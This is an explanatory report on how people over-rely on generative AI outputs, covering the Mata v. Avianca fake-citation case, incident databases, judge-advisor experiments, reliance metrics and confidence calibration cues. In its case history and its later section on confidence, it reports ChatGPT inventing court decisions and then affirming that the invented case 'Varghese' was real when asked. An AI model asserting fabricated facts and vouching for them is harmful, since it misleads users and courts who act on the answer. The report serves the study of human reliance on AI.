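# Measuring human overreliance on generative AI outputs

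## What overreliance is and what the 2023 framework asked evaluators to do

Overreliance on generative AI means accepting wrong output from an AI system, or letting the system make decisions it should not. Generative AI systems, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, produce text, code, images and other content. A wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it, so how people treat wrong answers matters as well as how often they occur.

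The New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* is a well-known example. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz practised in state courts, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT, which he had never used before, for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. ChatGPT produced excerpts from six decisions that do not exist, and Schwartz cited them in a March 2023 filing. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that Schwartz had searched for the full text of one of them, "Varghese", and failed to find it, but still put it before the court. Schwartz testified that he had taken ChatGPT for something like a "super search engine". His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after reading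 it for style and grammar, without looking at any of the cases. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material.

Overreliance is usually unintentional, so the word fits the lawyers' first filing in this case much better than their later ones. They stood by the fake decisions after Avianca's counsel and then the court had failed to find them. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean at that point, and he found that they had acted in bad faith.

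Reliance is the act of following an AI output or delegating to the AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour and not a feeling. Underreliance is the opposite failure to overreliance: a person rejects or does not use AI help that would have improved the result. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, arrange the possibilities in a grid like this one:

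| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance on oneself |

The grid doesn't cover delegation. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether they should leave a marriage has arguably overrelied on it, even though the advice can't be checked against a correct answer.

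### Trust, automation bias and dependence

Trust is a willingness to depend on a system because one expects it to do well. It often leads to reliance, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also follow a system to save time or effort, and Schwartz called ChatGPT his "last resort" after the firm's research service had failed him. A survey of how much people trust a chatbot therefore cannot show how often they follow its mistakes. What people say they would do can also differ from what they do. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle.

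Automation bias is one cause of overreliance. It is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information or one's own checking. When Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, Schwartz's reaction, by his own account, was that ChatGPT must be finding them somewhere and that they might be unpublished or hard to access. (Castel did not believe everything Schwartz said about when his doubts began.)

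Dependence is a pattern of use in which a person routinely substitutes AI for their own judgement or learning. Ibrahim and colleagues call it overdependence and reserve "overreliance" for failures in single instances. Either can occur without the other. Schwartz overrelied on ChatGPT the first time he used it, before he could have formed a habit. A person who lets a chatbot draft every email depends on it, but does not overrely on it if the emails are good. Whether such a habit erodes people's skills is a separate empirical question.

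The definition gets harder to apply when the person could not have known better. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security vulnerability. Suppose one programmer knows enough about security to see the flaw but doesn't look, while another wouldn't find it even after an hour of looking. Both overrelied under what Passi and colleagues call the outcome-graded approach, which considers only whether the accepted output was correct. In the strategy-graded approach, overreliance depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Passi and colleagues take this distinction from Fok and Weld (2023). If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even in the rare case when it is wrong. By that standard, the expert still overrelied if their own review would have been better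 than the AI's code, but the novice may have acted reasonably.

That seems too lenient if the novice could have run a security scanner or asked a colleague, options that a comparison between the AI alone and the programmer alone leaves out. Most experiments grade by outcome and would count the two programmers alike. This works for counting, but it hides a difference that matters when choosing a remedy, because a reminder to check the code might help the expert but would do little for the novice.

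Research on overreliance predates generative AI. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the operator with the tasks designers could not automate and the exhausting work of monitoring. Operators then get less practice but must still step in at rare and crucial moments, so they need more training than before. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the misuse of automation, which corresponds to overreliance, from its disuse, which corresponds to underreliance. Researchers also separated errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Schwartz's filing was an error of commission, while a developer who ships a bug because an AI code review did not mention it makes an error of omission.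 Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe overreliance in terms of commission, so errors of omission may get less attention than they deserve.

### The entry in the 2023 framework

By 2023, there were decades of research on operators and machines, but no standard way to evaluate generative AI's effects on people and society. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) tried to move towards one in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, starting from workshops with thirty experts. They divided social impacts into two levels. Seven categories, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, concern the base system, meaning a model without a particular application. Five broader categories concern people and society. The first, "Trustworthiness and Autonomy", includes "Overreliance on Outputs" alongside entries on trust in media and on privacy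 and sense of self.

In section 4.1.2, a short entry on overreliance, Solaiman and colleagues write that people are prone to overestimate AI, especially when its outputs appear authoritative or when time is short. The fake decisions in the Avianca case looked authoritative because they included docket numbers and the names of real judges. Solaiman and colleagues write that automation bias and anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a system, may also contribute to unfounded trust and reliance. The main harm they describe is the spread of biased and inaccurate information, which gets worse when attackers can trick a system into producing falsehoods.

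This is a reasonable, if brief, account of the causes, but the suggested evaluations are weaker. For text, Solaiman and colleagues propose testing whether a model refuses to answer questions that involve non-existent concepts or false premises. For code, they propose evaluating inaccurate outputs for their limitations and hazards. They suggest no evaluations for images, audio or video.

The false-premise test is relevant to what Schwartz did. He asked ChatGPT for specific holdings in federal cases where an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, which takes for granted that such holdings exist. Had ChatGPT replied that it knew of none, he would have had no fake cases to cite. But no person takes part in the test. The expected number of wrong answers that people accept is

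$$N \times P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

where $N$ is the number of answers people receive, $P(\text{wrong})$ is the model's error rate and $P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$ is how often people accept an answer when it is wrong. The false-premise test bears on the error rate, and only for one kind of question. Overreliance as a behaviour is in the acceptance rate, which one can only learn by observing people.

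The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Automation researchers call it "learned carelessness" when operators check a machine less after it has proved very reliable. A model could improve on false-premise questions every year while its users became worse at catching the remaining errors. Total harm might still fall, but the test results would not show that users had become worse at catching errors.

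Most of the mitigations in the entry likewise act on developers and sellers. Solaiman and colleagues list vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws), databases of AI incidents, parts of the EU's AI Act, and the US Federal Trade Commission's protection against exaggerated claims about AI products. The AI Act's labelling of AI-generated content is the measure most likely to reach the person reading an output. A label would not have helped Schwartz, who knew that his cases came from ChatGPT, but it might have alerted LoDuca, who relied on a colleague of more than twenty-five years and apparently asked nothing about the research.

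The framework covers effects on skills separately, under "Labor and Creativity", where Solaiman and colleagues suggest mostly economic measures, such as productivity, salaries and unemployment. A worker who produces as much as ever with AI but could no longer do the job without it would show no problem on any of them. Separating the two topics makes some sense, because one wrong answer and a gradual loss of skill need different measurements, but an evaluator who follows only the overreliance entry would never test for skill loss.

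### Who evaluates social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues used the framework's categories in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (November 2025) to map what developers and outsiders report. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from third parties. They scored each for detail from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation and its context). Developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

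Part of that gap probably comes from the sampling. Reuel and colleagues included model releases whether or not the developer reported any evaluation, but they found outside sources by searching for evaluations. An average of 0.77 is still poor, since even a vague mention earns a 1. The scores also measure how much a report disclosed, not whether the evaluation was sound.

None of these figures covers overreliance. Reuel and colleagues limited the study to the seven base-system categories and excluded the people-and-society level, because effects at that level depend on how and where people deploy a model. That scope is defensible for a study of foundation models, but it leaves open how many developers test for overreliance. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or are a regulatory requirement.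 If that is typical, developers would test whether users catch a product's mistakes only if a regulator required it or paying customers wanted it.

### Counting incidents

The closest thing to a society-level figure comes from reports of harm. In the May 2026 revision of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports. They gave each entry's title and description to three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) with identical instructions, and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three labelled it so. The instructions covered all kinds of AI but excluded deepfake scams and plain malfunctions. All three models labelled 147 incidents (11%) as overreliance. The number of such incidents grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance's share of all reported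 incidents as "sustained", so overreliance incidents seem to have grown in line with reported incidents generally.

The labels are rough. One of the researchers coded 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' votes and agreed with the models on 78. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.53, which counts as moderate. Ibrahim and colleagues say the models had labelled 50 of these 100 incidents as overreliance, but their results table gives 37%, and the other figures in the table fit 37% too. If the table is right, the human coder saw overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had not labelled as overreliance. Applying that fraction to the 1,192 incidents outside the 147 gives about 200 more cases, which is more than the models found. This is a crude extrapolation from one coder and 63 incidents, but it suggests that 147 is an undercount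 even of the cases in the database. Ibrahim and colleagues use the labels only to describe a trend.

Even if every incident were labeled correctly, incident reports would not give a rate of overreliance. Calculating one requires the number of times an AI output was wrong and a person could have accepted or rejected it. The reports don't include that number, because users who catch a mistake have no incident to report and users who never notice one can't report it. Overreliance's share of all incidents can't replace the rate, since it also depends on what else people report. For example, more reports of deepfake scams would lower that share even if people relied on chatbots as much as before.

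Court records have the same problem, even though judges and opposing lawyers have good reason to look for fake citations. Charlotin's database includes a case only when a court has found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material, so a fake citation that nobody caught is not counted. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By November 2026 the total was 2,334, but the number of new cases per quarter had begun to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third.

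Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, according to Robert. If that is right, lawyers received fewer fake cases, and the decline is not evidence that they check more carefully than Schwartz did. Some of the decline may also be due to delays in finding cases. The 712 earlier cases and those from 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 2,102, about 230 short of the total, most likely because older decisions keep turning up. If so, the counts for recent quarters may grow too. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many fake citations AI tools gave lawyers and how many of those the lawyers removed before filing, but courts see neither number.

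## How experiments measure the acceptance of wrong answers

Experimenters know which outputs are wrong and see how each participant responds to them, so they can count both the wrong answers people accept and the ones they catch. The usual method is the judge-advisor design, which psychologists first used to study advice between people. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this kind of stepwise procedure.

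### What each measure counts

Let $I$ be the person's initial answer, $A$ the AI's advice and $F$ the final answer. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\#(F = A)}{\#(\text{all decisions})}$$

Agreement includes answers that the person would have given anyway. The switch fraction leaves these out by considering only decisions in which the person and the AI started out apart:

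$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\#(F = A \text{ and } I \neq A)}{\#(I \neq A)}$$

When the answers are numbers, people often move only part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance they cover:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Someone who first estimates 20, sees the advice 60 and settles on 30 has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.25. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite an average of about 0.3 in earlier research, and about 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It also doesn't account for whether the advice is correct, so moving halfway towards an inaccurate estimate scores the same as moving halfway towards an accurate one.

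Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, bring in correctness with two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people who start out wrong adopt right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people who start out right keep their answer against wrong advice:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\#(I \text{ wrong}, A \text{ right}, F \text{ right})}{\#(I \text{ wrong}, A \text{ right})} \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\#(I \text{ right}, A \text{ wrong}, F \text{ right})}{\#(I \text{ right}, A \text{ wrong})}$$

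Both would be 1 for a person who always knew whom to believe. Here is an invented example with 200 decisions:

| AI's advice | Person's first answer | Decisions | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 right, 12 wrong |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 20 | 20 wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 45 right, 15 wrong |
| Right | Right | 80 | 80 right |

The person's final answer agrees with wrong advice in 32 of 60 cases (53%). But the person switches to wrong advice in only 12 of the 40 cases where they started out right (30%). RSR is therefore 28/40 = 0.70, and RAIR is 45/60 = 0.75. The person ends up right in 153 of the 200 decisions (76.5%), compared with 60% for the person alone and 70% for the AI alone.

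Whether the overreliance rate here is 53% or 30% depends on the definition. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, list all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers, with the labels that three definitions give them. The traditional definition, which ignores the first answer, counts the 20 shared errors as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. (A third definition, "technology dominance", uses the name "beneficial over-reliance" for a person who starts out wrong and adopts right advice, which most people would call the whole point of having an advisor.)

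The 53% figure is the better measure of how many AI errors get past human review, and the 30% figure is better for how often the AI misleads people. The 30% may be a little low, because people whose wrong answers the AI confirmed might otherwise have come to doubt them.

Measuring the two directions separately also helps researchers see what a remedy changes. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews and, for about half of them, highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict. The highlighting raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR went from 72% to 69%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations therefore helped people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations in plain language. They raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8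 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of trials with explanations and 40.0% without, so the gain must have come from trials in which the advice was right.

### The same gap among pathologists

The difference between agreeing and switching can be much larger in real data. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that classifies images of lung tissue and generates no text. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model's predictions, in two sessions four weeks apart. The predictions raised their accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points.

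The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these (77.5%). This rate overstates overreliance, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong.

The rate of 12 out of 120 understates how readily pathologists gave up a right diagnosis, because in most of the 120 cases their unaided diagnosis was already wrong. They ended up right in 26 cases, and in one other they ended up wrong without matching the prediction. So at most 39 of the unaided diagnoses (12 + 26 + 1) were right, and the pathologists gave up at least 31% of those.

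This figure is rough. The unaided diagnosis came from a separate session, which some pathologists did second, so a changed diagnosis may not be a response to the AI. Another 20 times, a pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it but did not adopt a wrong prediction. If all eight pathologists saw the same predictions, the 120 wrong predictions come from only 15 cases.

### An optional chatbot that is wrong half the time

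The largest of these experiments with a generative system did not collect a first answer from participants. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three studies with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

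Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden prompts made it give the right answer on about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each with a short rationale. In Study 1, 121 people without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. The 238 people with one answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was wrong, a loss of 14 points (15 in the abstract). They were also more confident in their answers than the people without a chatbot (77% versus 65%).

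Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny. However, the 79.8% measures agreement, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give on their own. Someone who worked out 10 cents alone and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered.

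The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much wrong advice lowered accuracy when people opened the chat. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all wrong-advice trials, but people opened the chat in only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot made no difference to people who left it closed, accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3/0.528) where they opened it. People followed the wrong answer in about 80 of every 100 trials in which they opened the chat. In about 27 of those 80 they would have been right without it, and in the other 53 they would probably have been wrong anyway. Even so, at most 20 of the 100 trials ended with a right answer, so the wrong advice eliminated more than half of the right answers people would otherwise have given.

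Study 2 gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Study 3 paid some participants $0.20 and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right.

| Study and condition | Accuracy without chatbot | Accuracy with optional chatbot | Followed wrong advice after opening chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 51% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
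| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no incentives | 42.4% | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 57.7% |

Time pressure made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice. Payment and feedback more than doubled how often people overrode wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People in that group also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so it isn't clear which of them caused the improvement.

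The middle columns are easy to overlook. A chatbot that was wrong about half the time still raised average accuracy in every condition except the one with incentives and feedback. (The figures without a chatbot in Studies 2 and 3 come from a single question per person, so small differences mean little.)

People differed a great deal in how likely they were to follow wrong advice. In Study 1, participants with higher trust in AI were more likely to follow it, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

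### Why other studies report much lower rates

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. They counted automation bias when an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI prediction, which happened in only about 7% of the 560 assisted estimates.

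This doesn't show that experts resist wrong advice ten times better than the participants in Shaw and Nave's studies. The 560 include all the estimates for which the AI was right, and all those for which the expert had been wrong to begin with. The same behaviour can look severe or negligible depending on the denominator:

| What the rate measures | Invented example | Lung pathology trial |
|---|---|---|
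| Final answers that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 53% (32/60) | 77.5% (93/120) |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice, out of right answers that met wrong advice | 30% (12/40) | at least 31% (12/39) |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice, out of all assisted decisions | 6% (12/200) | 0.2% (12/5,264) |

The 7% belongs in the bottom row. Rates in that row fall as the AI improves, even if people never check its answers. They are useful for estimating total harm in a clinic but are a poor measure of how people respond to an error when they see one. The 25% threshold also misses some of the AI's influence. An expert whom the AI moves from 60% to 90% has made no error by this standard, while one who moves from 24% to 26% may have.

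Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. Since everyone answered before seeing the advice, errors that a participant shared with the algorithm from the start don't count, and rates from this design should be well below agreement rates like Shaw and Nave's 79.8%. Comparing the algorithm with the human analyst can show whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Only 45% of the cadets they invited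 completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested.

### When accepting a wrong answer is rational

The case for grading reliance by strategy instead of outcome is also a serious objection to treating any of these rates as a measure of bad judgement. Step by step, it goes as follows:

1. When the person and the AI disagree, the AI is right more often.
2. The person can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.
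3. Checking by other means would cost more than it is worth.
4. So the person does best by following the AI every time, which means accepting every one of its errors.

Schemmer and colleagues accept this reasoning for errors that follow no detectable pattern. In the invented example, a person who always followed the AI would accept all 60 wrong answers and have an RSR of 0, the worst possible score, but would be right 70% of the time instead of 60%.

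The first premise clearly holds in the lung pathology trial. The model was right in 97.7% of the assisted diagnoses, while the pathologists who used it were right in 91.7%, so they would have done better by always following it. Most of their remaining errors, roughly 350 of them, occurred when the model was right, so underreliance reduced accuracy far more than overreliance did.

The first premise barely holds in Shaw and Nave's studies, since the chatbot was right about half the time, only a little more often than people working alone. Participants didn't know that, and anyone with experience of chatbots could reasonably have expected better. The second and third premises are also weaker in these studies. Anyone can check the price of the ball with a little arithmetic, and participants given incentives and feedback caught many more of the errors.

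Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, answer the objection by separating two ways of losing accuracy. One is following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other is following it on the wrong occasions. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to pay off. Let $R$ be the ideal decision-maker's expected score and $R_0$ the score from always going with the better of the two advisors. $B$ is the score people actually achieve, and $R^m$ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as they do. Then

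$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Suppose that in the invented example a careful enough reader could always tell who was right. The person and the AI disagree in 100 of the 200 decisions, and the AI is right in 60 of those. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in those 60 and score 90%. The real person follows it in 57 (45 + 12). Someone who followed it in 57 of the 60 cases where it was right would score 88.5%. With $R_0$ at 70% and $B$ at 76.5%, the reliance loss is 1.5/20 = 0.075 and the discrimination loss is 12/20 = 0.60. Most of the loss therefore comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions. Advising this person to trust the AI less would be a mistake, because they already follow it slightly less often than they should.

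If nobody could tell right advice from wrong, $R$ would equal $R_0$ and always following the AI would be ideal. The objection is therefore a special case in the framework. It doesn't apply in the example, where the person does better than the 70% they would get by always following the AI.

This is a good reply, but it has two drawbacks. The ideal decision-maker knows all the relevant probabilities, which real users don't, so part of the discrimination loss may be unavoidable for them. Guo, Wu and colleagues also redefine overreliance as following the AI too often overall, so accepting a single error can't count as overreliance. That definition suits a clinic that handles thousands of cases, but it fits *Mata v. Avianca* badly unless the scoring rule penalizes a single fake citation very heavily.

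### Long conversations and open-ended text

All of these measures need a question with a known answer, one piece of advice and one final decision. A long conversation with a chatbot has none of these. The user's second question depends on the first reply, so after a few turns the user has no independently reached answer to compare with the advice. Schwartz, for example, never had his own list of cases to compare with ChatGPT's.

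Simply using an AI repeatedly can cause a judge-advisor experiment to understate reliance on it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever with an AI's help. They noticed that repeated use could influence the answers people gave before they saw the AI's next piece of advice. A judge-advisor experiment would treat that earlier influence as the person's own judgement.

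When the output is open-ended text, researchers must also decide what to count. Suppose a chatbot drafts a memo with 30 factual statements, three of them false, and the user corrects two. Researchers who score the memo as a whole would record that the user accepted a wrong output, while those who score each statement would record that the user accepted one error out of three.

Researchers could instead measure how similar the final text is to the AI's draft, which is the equivalent of the agreement fraction. This score can also misrank writers. Someone who keeps 95% of a draft but fixes its one false figure would appear more reliant than someone who rewrites every sentence but keeps the false figure, even though only the second writer has overrelied on the AI. Checking whether known errors remain in the final text would avoid this problem, but someone has to plant or find the errors first.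 Researchers would also need a comparison group that writes without AI, because people put false figures into memos unaided.

Logs can show whether users opened a source or how long they waited before copying an answer. Shaw and Nave logged who opened the chat, and without that record they could not have distinguished people who rejected wrong advice from people who never saw it. But logs miss any checking that happens elsewhere, and checking doesn't guarantee a good decision. Schwartz's failed search for "Varghese", for example, would have appeared in a log as a check.

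For some requests, such as whether to leave a marriage, researchers have no errors to track. They would instead have to judge whether the person should have delegated the decision at all, which none of the formulas above can measure.

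## How stated confidence and human-like style change reliance

Chatbot users rarely know which answers are wrong, so they rely on cues such as how confident an answer sounds, and these cues can mislead them. When the lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese", a case it had invented, was real, it replied that it was.

### Three kinds of confidence

A model's internal confidence is how strongly its computations favour an answer. Researchers estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or by asking the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree. Conveyed confidence is what the wording or display expresses, as in "definitely" or "85% confident". The reader then forms their own confidence in the answer, which is the main influence on whether they accept it.

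Each of these can be well or badly calibrated. Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answer is right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages these gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

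Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of those that are right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. If the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 of them are right, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. To help with that, confidence has to differ between right and wrong answers. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

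*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) measures two gaps between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so some of the information readers lacked was already in the model.

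Reading AI output can also raise people's confidence in themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, and gave a random selection of 300 participants a plan from GPT-4. Seeing the plan raised their confidence in both the AI and their own planning. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan, an omission that a confident reader is unlikely to look for. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss that step.

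### What a confidence cue has to achieve

A warning or a confidence score should lower acceptance of wrong answers more than it lowers acceptance of right ones. Otherwise it only makes people more cautious. Let $w$ and $r$ be the shares of wrong and right answers that people accept without the cue, and $w'$ and $r'$ the shares with it. The cue passes if

$$w - w' > r - r'$$

or, equivalently, if it widens the difference between the two acceptance rates.

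A cue can pass this test and still make decisions worse. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 900 right, and a cue cuts people's acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 60% and of right answers from 95% to 90%. The cue passes easily, but people catch 20 more errors and reject 45 more right answers, leaving them with 25 fewer right answers overall. A cue has to be more precise when the AI is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject.

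In an early study, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrasing ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that chance could explain. Small changes in wording seem to matter a good deal, so the result is hard to generalize.

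*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested numerical displays of uncertainty on similar medical questions. Each of the 192 participants saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the argument (the "relation" level), or for single words (the "token" level), with darker red marking less certain words.

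| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.7% | 82.7% | 31.0 points |
| The whole answer | 55.1% | 76.6% | 21.5 points |
| Steps of the argument | 51.9% | 82.0% | 30.1 points |
| Single words | 57.3% | 88.6% | 31.3 points |

None of the displays clearly passes. Marking single words raised agreement with right and wrong answers about equally, widening the difference by only 0.3 points. The score for the whole answer, if anything, made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the variation in the last column could be due to chance. In a second set of figures from the study, people accepted 47.2% of wrong answers without any display, and on those figures all three displays fail. Scores for the whole answer and for steps of the argument lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, but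 by similar amounts whether the AI was right or wrong. Accuracy did not improve in any group.

The step-by-step display also reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on a source link in about 32% of trials, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge reliability without outside sources. If so, it was a poor substitute for those sources, since people accepted as many wrong answers with it as without it.

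Inaccurate confidence scores may explain this result, since models often report high confidence in wrong answers. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with accurate scores because they wanted to test what current methods produce. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of accurate scores. It also used a different estimation method and visual design at each level of detail, so it can't isolate the effect of detail.

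In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a gardening, maths or medical question, either correctly or incorrectly. Most participants also saw a high- or low-confidence cue that was unrelated to whether the answer was right, which separated their response to the cue from the cue's quality. High-confidence cues raised ratings of accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, about equally for right and wrong answers. The answer's actual correctness changed ratings by almost exactly the same amount.

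The labels could still help despite this result. If high-confidence labels went mostly to right answers, readers who gave every label the same weight would still accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even if they spotted no errors themselves. The experiment also measured ratings of a screenshot, and small shifts in ratings may not change what people do.

Even an accurate confidence label can mislead people if they interpret it differently than its maker intended. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. Someone who reads "85% confident" that way will rely on the answer more than the number warrants.

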